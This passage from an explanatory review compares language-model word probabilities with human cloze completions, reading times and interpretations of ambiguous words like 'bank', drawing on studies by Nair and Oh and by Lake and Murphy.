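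The study included six measures of reading. Two came from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to see each new word. The other four came from eye-tracking data for two of the collections. For each collection, Nair and Oh used the time until the eyes first left a word in either direction, and the time until they moved past it to the right, including any looks back.

The baseline model predicted reading times from basic properties such as a word's length, frequency and position. Other models added surprisal estimated from human completions, GPT-2 surprisal or both, and all were tested on held-out data. On all four eye-tracking measures, adding GPT-2 surprisal improved predictions that already used human surprisal, but not vice versa. On the two self-paced measures, neither predictor worked well and the difference between them was not significant.

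### Three explanations for GPT-2's advantage

Nair and Oh tested three possible reasons for this result. For each one, they removed some information from GPT-2's probabilities and checked whether the predictions became worse.

Their resolution hypothesis is that human completions are too few to distinguish unlikely words. With 40 answers, a word that nobody gave looks the same whether its probability is one in 1,000 or one in a million. Nair and Oh therefore drew as many sample words from GPT-2 as people had given answers, and estimated probabilities from the counts:

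P(word) = (number of times the word was drawn + 1) / (number of draws + 200)

They used the same formula for the human answers. Adding 1 prevents a probability of zero, whose surprisal would be infinite.

The semantic hypothesis is that GPT-2 distinguishes words with similar meanings, such as "couch" and "sofa", more finely than human completions do. To remove these distinctions, Nair and Oh sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into 80 clusters of similar tokens and gave each token the total probability of its cluster.

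Their frequency hypothesis is that GPT-2 gives useful probabilities to rare words, which people seldom write as completions. They replaced the probability of every token that occurs fewer than 10 times per million words with the same tiny value, and rescaled the probabilities of the other tokens.

The following invented example shows how each change affects three possible endings for "She sat down on the ____". In 40 draws, "sofa" comes up eight times, "couch" four times and "settee" never, and only "settee" counts as rare.

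| Word | Original | From 40 draws | By cluster | Rare words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.20 | 0.038 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| couch | 0.10 | 0.021 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| settee | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

Across all six measures combined, all three changes made GPT-2 a significantly worse predictor of reading times. The loss was clearest for eye movements in a collection of paragraphs from news, science magazines and fiction, where human completions now improved on the altered GPT-2. The effect was smaller in the other eye-tracking collection, whose sentences contain only common words.

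The sampling result suggests that human completions did worse largely because there were too few of them. When GPT-2's probabilities also came from a small number of draws, they no longer did better than those from human completions. More completions might therefore help, but about 3,000 people would have to complete a sentence for a word with a probability of 0.001 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

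The cluster result is weaker evidence that readers distinguish near-synonyms, because the clusters are much broader than "couch" and "sofa". With about 50,000 tokens in 80 clusters, each contains more than 600 on average. One of Nair and Oh's example clusters contains "leg", "tongue" and "lung", so predictions would get worse even if readers only distinguished legs from lungs. Their finest version had 1,000 clusters and gave similar results, but those clusters still average about 50 tokens each.

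They also tried counting similar words when scoring human completions, so that someone who wrote "couch" would count as partly expecting "sofa". This predicted reading times poorly, and it worked no better with words sampled from GPT-2.

### Better predictions without the same expectations

A model's probabilities can predict behaviour better than human completions do without matching what readers expect. Nair and Oh warn that GPT-2's probabilities may fit reading times for reasons unrelated to human prediction. For instance, a word's surprisal could reflect how often people have seen the phrase it appears in, and that familiarity might help them recognise the word faster even if they hadn't predicted it.

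Larger Pythia models match human completions better, but earlier studies have usually found that larger models predict reading times worse. If both measures simply reflected what people expect, the same models should do best on both. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that completing a sentence depends more on meaning and distant context, whereas reading depends more on local word patterns and on how words look.

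Buxó-Lugo and colleagues give a more striking example from the Natural Stories Corpus, a collection of self-paced reading times cited in more than 120 papers. In May 2025, its maintainers announced that the reading times in the original release were misaligned with the text by one word. Researchers had already found that surprisal predicted those misaligned times. This is plausible because difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next. But it shows that a statistical model can fit reading times well even when they are matched to the wrong words.

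Similar predictions can also come from different processes inside the models. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues applied the output formula to intermediate layers, as Scott and colleagues had done with ambiguous words. GPT-2's top predictions were mostly real words throughout its layers, while Pythia's early layers produced strings of symbols. RoBERTa's early layers predicted words, its middle layers predicted rare character sequences and punctuation, and its later layers predicted words again. Agreement with human completions can't show which of these processes, if any, resembles a reader's.

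### From a completion to an understanding

These results bear on the third inference, from a model's construal to a person's, but less directly than one might expect from the size of the norms. People writing a completion have time to think and can choose a word because it is clever, simple or easy to spell, whereas readers have to understand a word that someone else chose, often in a fraction of a second. Someone who would never have written "nest" after "feared encountering a" can still understand it immediately.

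Even when people give their honest best guess, their answers may not reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Suppose everyone thinks "boat" has a probability of 0.45, "ferry" 0.35 and "teller" 0.20. If they all write down the most likely word, "boat" gets a cloze probability of 1 and the others get 0. A model that assigned the same probabilities as these people would therefore appear to give "boat" far too low a probability.

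Combining answers can also hide differences between readers. Jacobs and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume everyone who completes a sentence draws from the same distribution. Suppose two groups of 100 people read about someone waiting at a bank. In one group, everyone is equally unsure whether "bank" means a riverside or a business. In the other, 50 people are certain it means a riverside and 50 are certain it means a business. Both groups could produce identical completions. A model that gave each sense a probability of 0.5 would match both averages but not the reading of anyone in the divided group. Such divisions do occur, since even experts often chose different words for the gap in sentences about machines.

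Different completions don't always mean different interpretations. "Hive", "swarm", "bee" and "nest" all fit a sentence about a man who is afraid of being stung. If a model prefers "swarm" and people prefer "hive", they may still have understood the sentence the same way. The correlation of 0.49 counts against using a model's exact probabilities in place of human ones, but it is not strong evidence that models and people choose different senses of ambiguous words. The sentences in the norms vary in how predictable their endings are, and the researchers did not select them for ambiguity.

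People's sentence completions are no more reliable than a model's fillers as evidence of which sense of an ambiguous word was chosen, because the most common completion may not belong to the most common sense. Substitutes for a visible word are better evidence of the chosen sense.

### Reference, perception and purpose

In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, Lake and Murphy (2021) make the more general objection that people's word meanings are connected to concepts, and through them to things in the world. Someone at dinner who remarks that a knife is dirty has recognised an object, noticed a problem with it and probably wants a clean one. A listener can pick out the knife and replace it. A probability for the word "knife" doesn't identify an object, describe how it looks or express what anyone wants.

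Their test of a theory of word meaning is whether it can support the ways people choose words to describe what they see and to pursue goals, follow instructions, understand new combinations of words, and change their beliefs when someone tells them a fact. For example, a person who takes "bank" to mean the riverside would know where to look for a friend waiting there, but assigning a high probability to "boat" does not give a model that ability.

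Lake and Murphy also explain why people can see more understanding in a list of related words than is there. In an older text-based model, the words closest to "statue" include "Acropolis", "Parthenon" and "sculptor". People who see this list can work out that the missing word has something to do with Greek art, but they rely on their own knowledge. Similarly, a researcher who sees "boat" and "ferry" among a model's fillers may be drawing on their own knowledge when they think of a river.

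Their tests of BERT show that small changes in wording can change the words it predicts. For "Sharks are fish but dolphins are ____", the larger BERT gave "mammals" a probability of 0.027 and "birds" 0.013. When they changed "but" to "and", "birds" rose to 0.14 and "mammals" only to 0.031. They then compared BERT's probabilities for four categories for 31 animals, using both the singular ("A squirrel is a ____") and the plural ("Squirrels are ____"). The two forms led to different categories for 51.6% of the animals.

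These results are good evidence against treating the words BERT fills in as firm beliefs, though they are out of date as a guide to language models in general. Many models in 2026 can process images and follow instructions, so they do some of what Lake and Murphy found missing. But researchers mostly fill masks with BERT and RoBERTa, which learned from text alone.

The usual reply is that patterns in text still capture much of what people expect. Lake and Murphy partly agree. They found that newer text-based models represented word similarity fairly well, and that BERT's representation of "bank" changed to fit the sentence. The table shows the cosine similarity between BERT's embedding of "bank" in three sentences and its embeddings of four other words, each placed in "She sees the ____".

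| Compared word | "She sees the bank" | "She swims toward the bank" | "She deposits it at the bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| shore | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| beach | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| ATM | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| treasury | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

With "swims", "bank" moves towards "shore" and away from "ATM". With "deposits", both money words are closer to "bank" than either water word is, though "treasury" is closer than "beach" by only 0.02. As Lake and Murphy say, this is an easy test, because it detects a shift in the right direction but not whether the model represents a riverside in detail.

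Such a shift may be enough for the third inference. A model doesn't need to know what mud feels like to distinguish the riverside sense of "bank" from the business sense in the same sentences as readers do. But Lake and Murphy's argument rules out the stronger claim that the model and the reader understand "bank" in the same way.

### Human data that would show interpretation

The most direct way to find out which sense people have chosen is to ask them. Researchers could show "He waited at the bank for an hour" and ask whether he was beside a river or at a financial business. They could then compare the model's preference between the senses with the share of people who chose each one. However, the question may suggest a sense that the reader hadn't considered.

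Asking readers to paraphrase a sentence avoids suggesting an answer. A reader who writes that the man "stood by the river" has clearly chosen a sense of "bank". But others will repeat the word, and researchers have to decide how to classify vague answers.

Reading times can show how people interpret an ambiguous word before anyone asks them, provided that a later word fits only one sense. In an invented example, people spend 430 milliseconds on "ferry" after "He waited at the bank for the", but 350 when "riverside" replaces "bank". They spend 360 milliseconds on "teller" after "bank" and 350 after "credit union". "Bank" therefore slows reading by 80 milliseconds when the sentence turns out to be about a river and by 10 when it is about money, which suggests that most readers had expected the financial sense. A real experiment would have to check that "riverside" doesn't speed up the reading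 of "ferry" simply because the words are related.

Completions would be more useful if the same people also reported which sense they had in mind. With both answers, a researcher could test separately whether a model's predictions fit the sense people report and whether it gives high probability to the same words once the sense is clear. Half the participants should report the sense before writing a completion, in case writing "boat" makes people think of a river.
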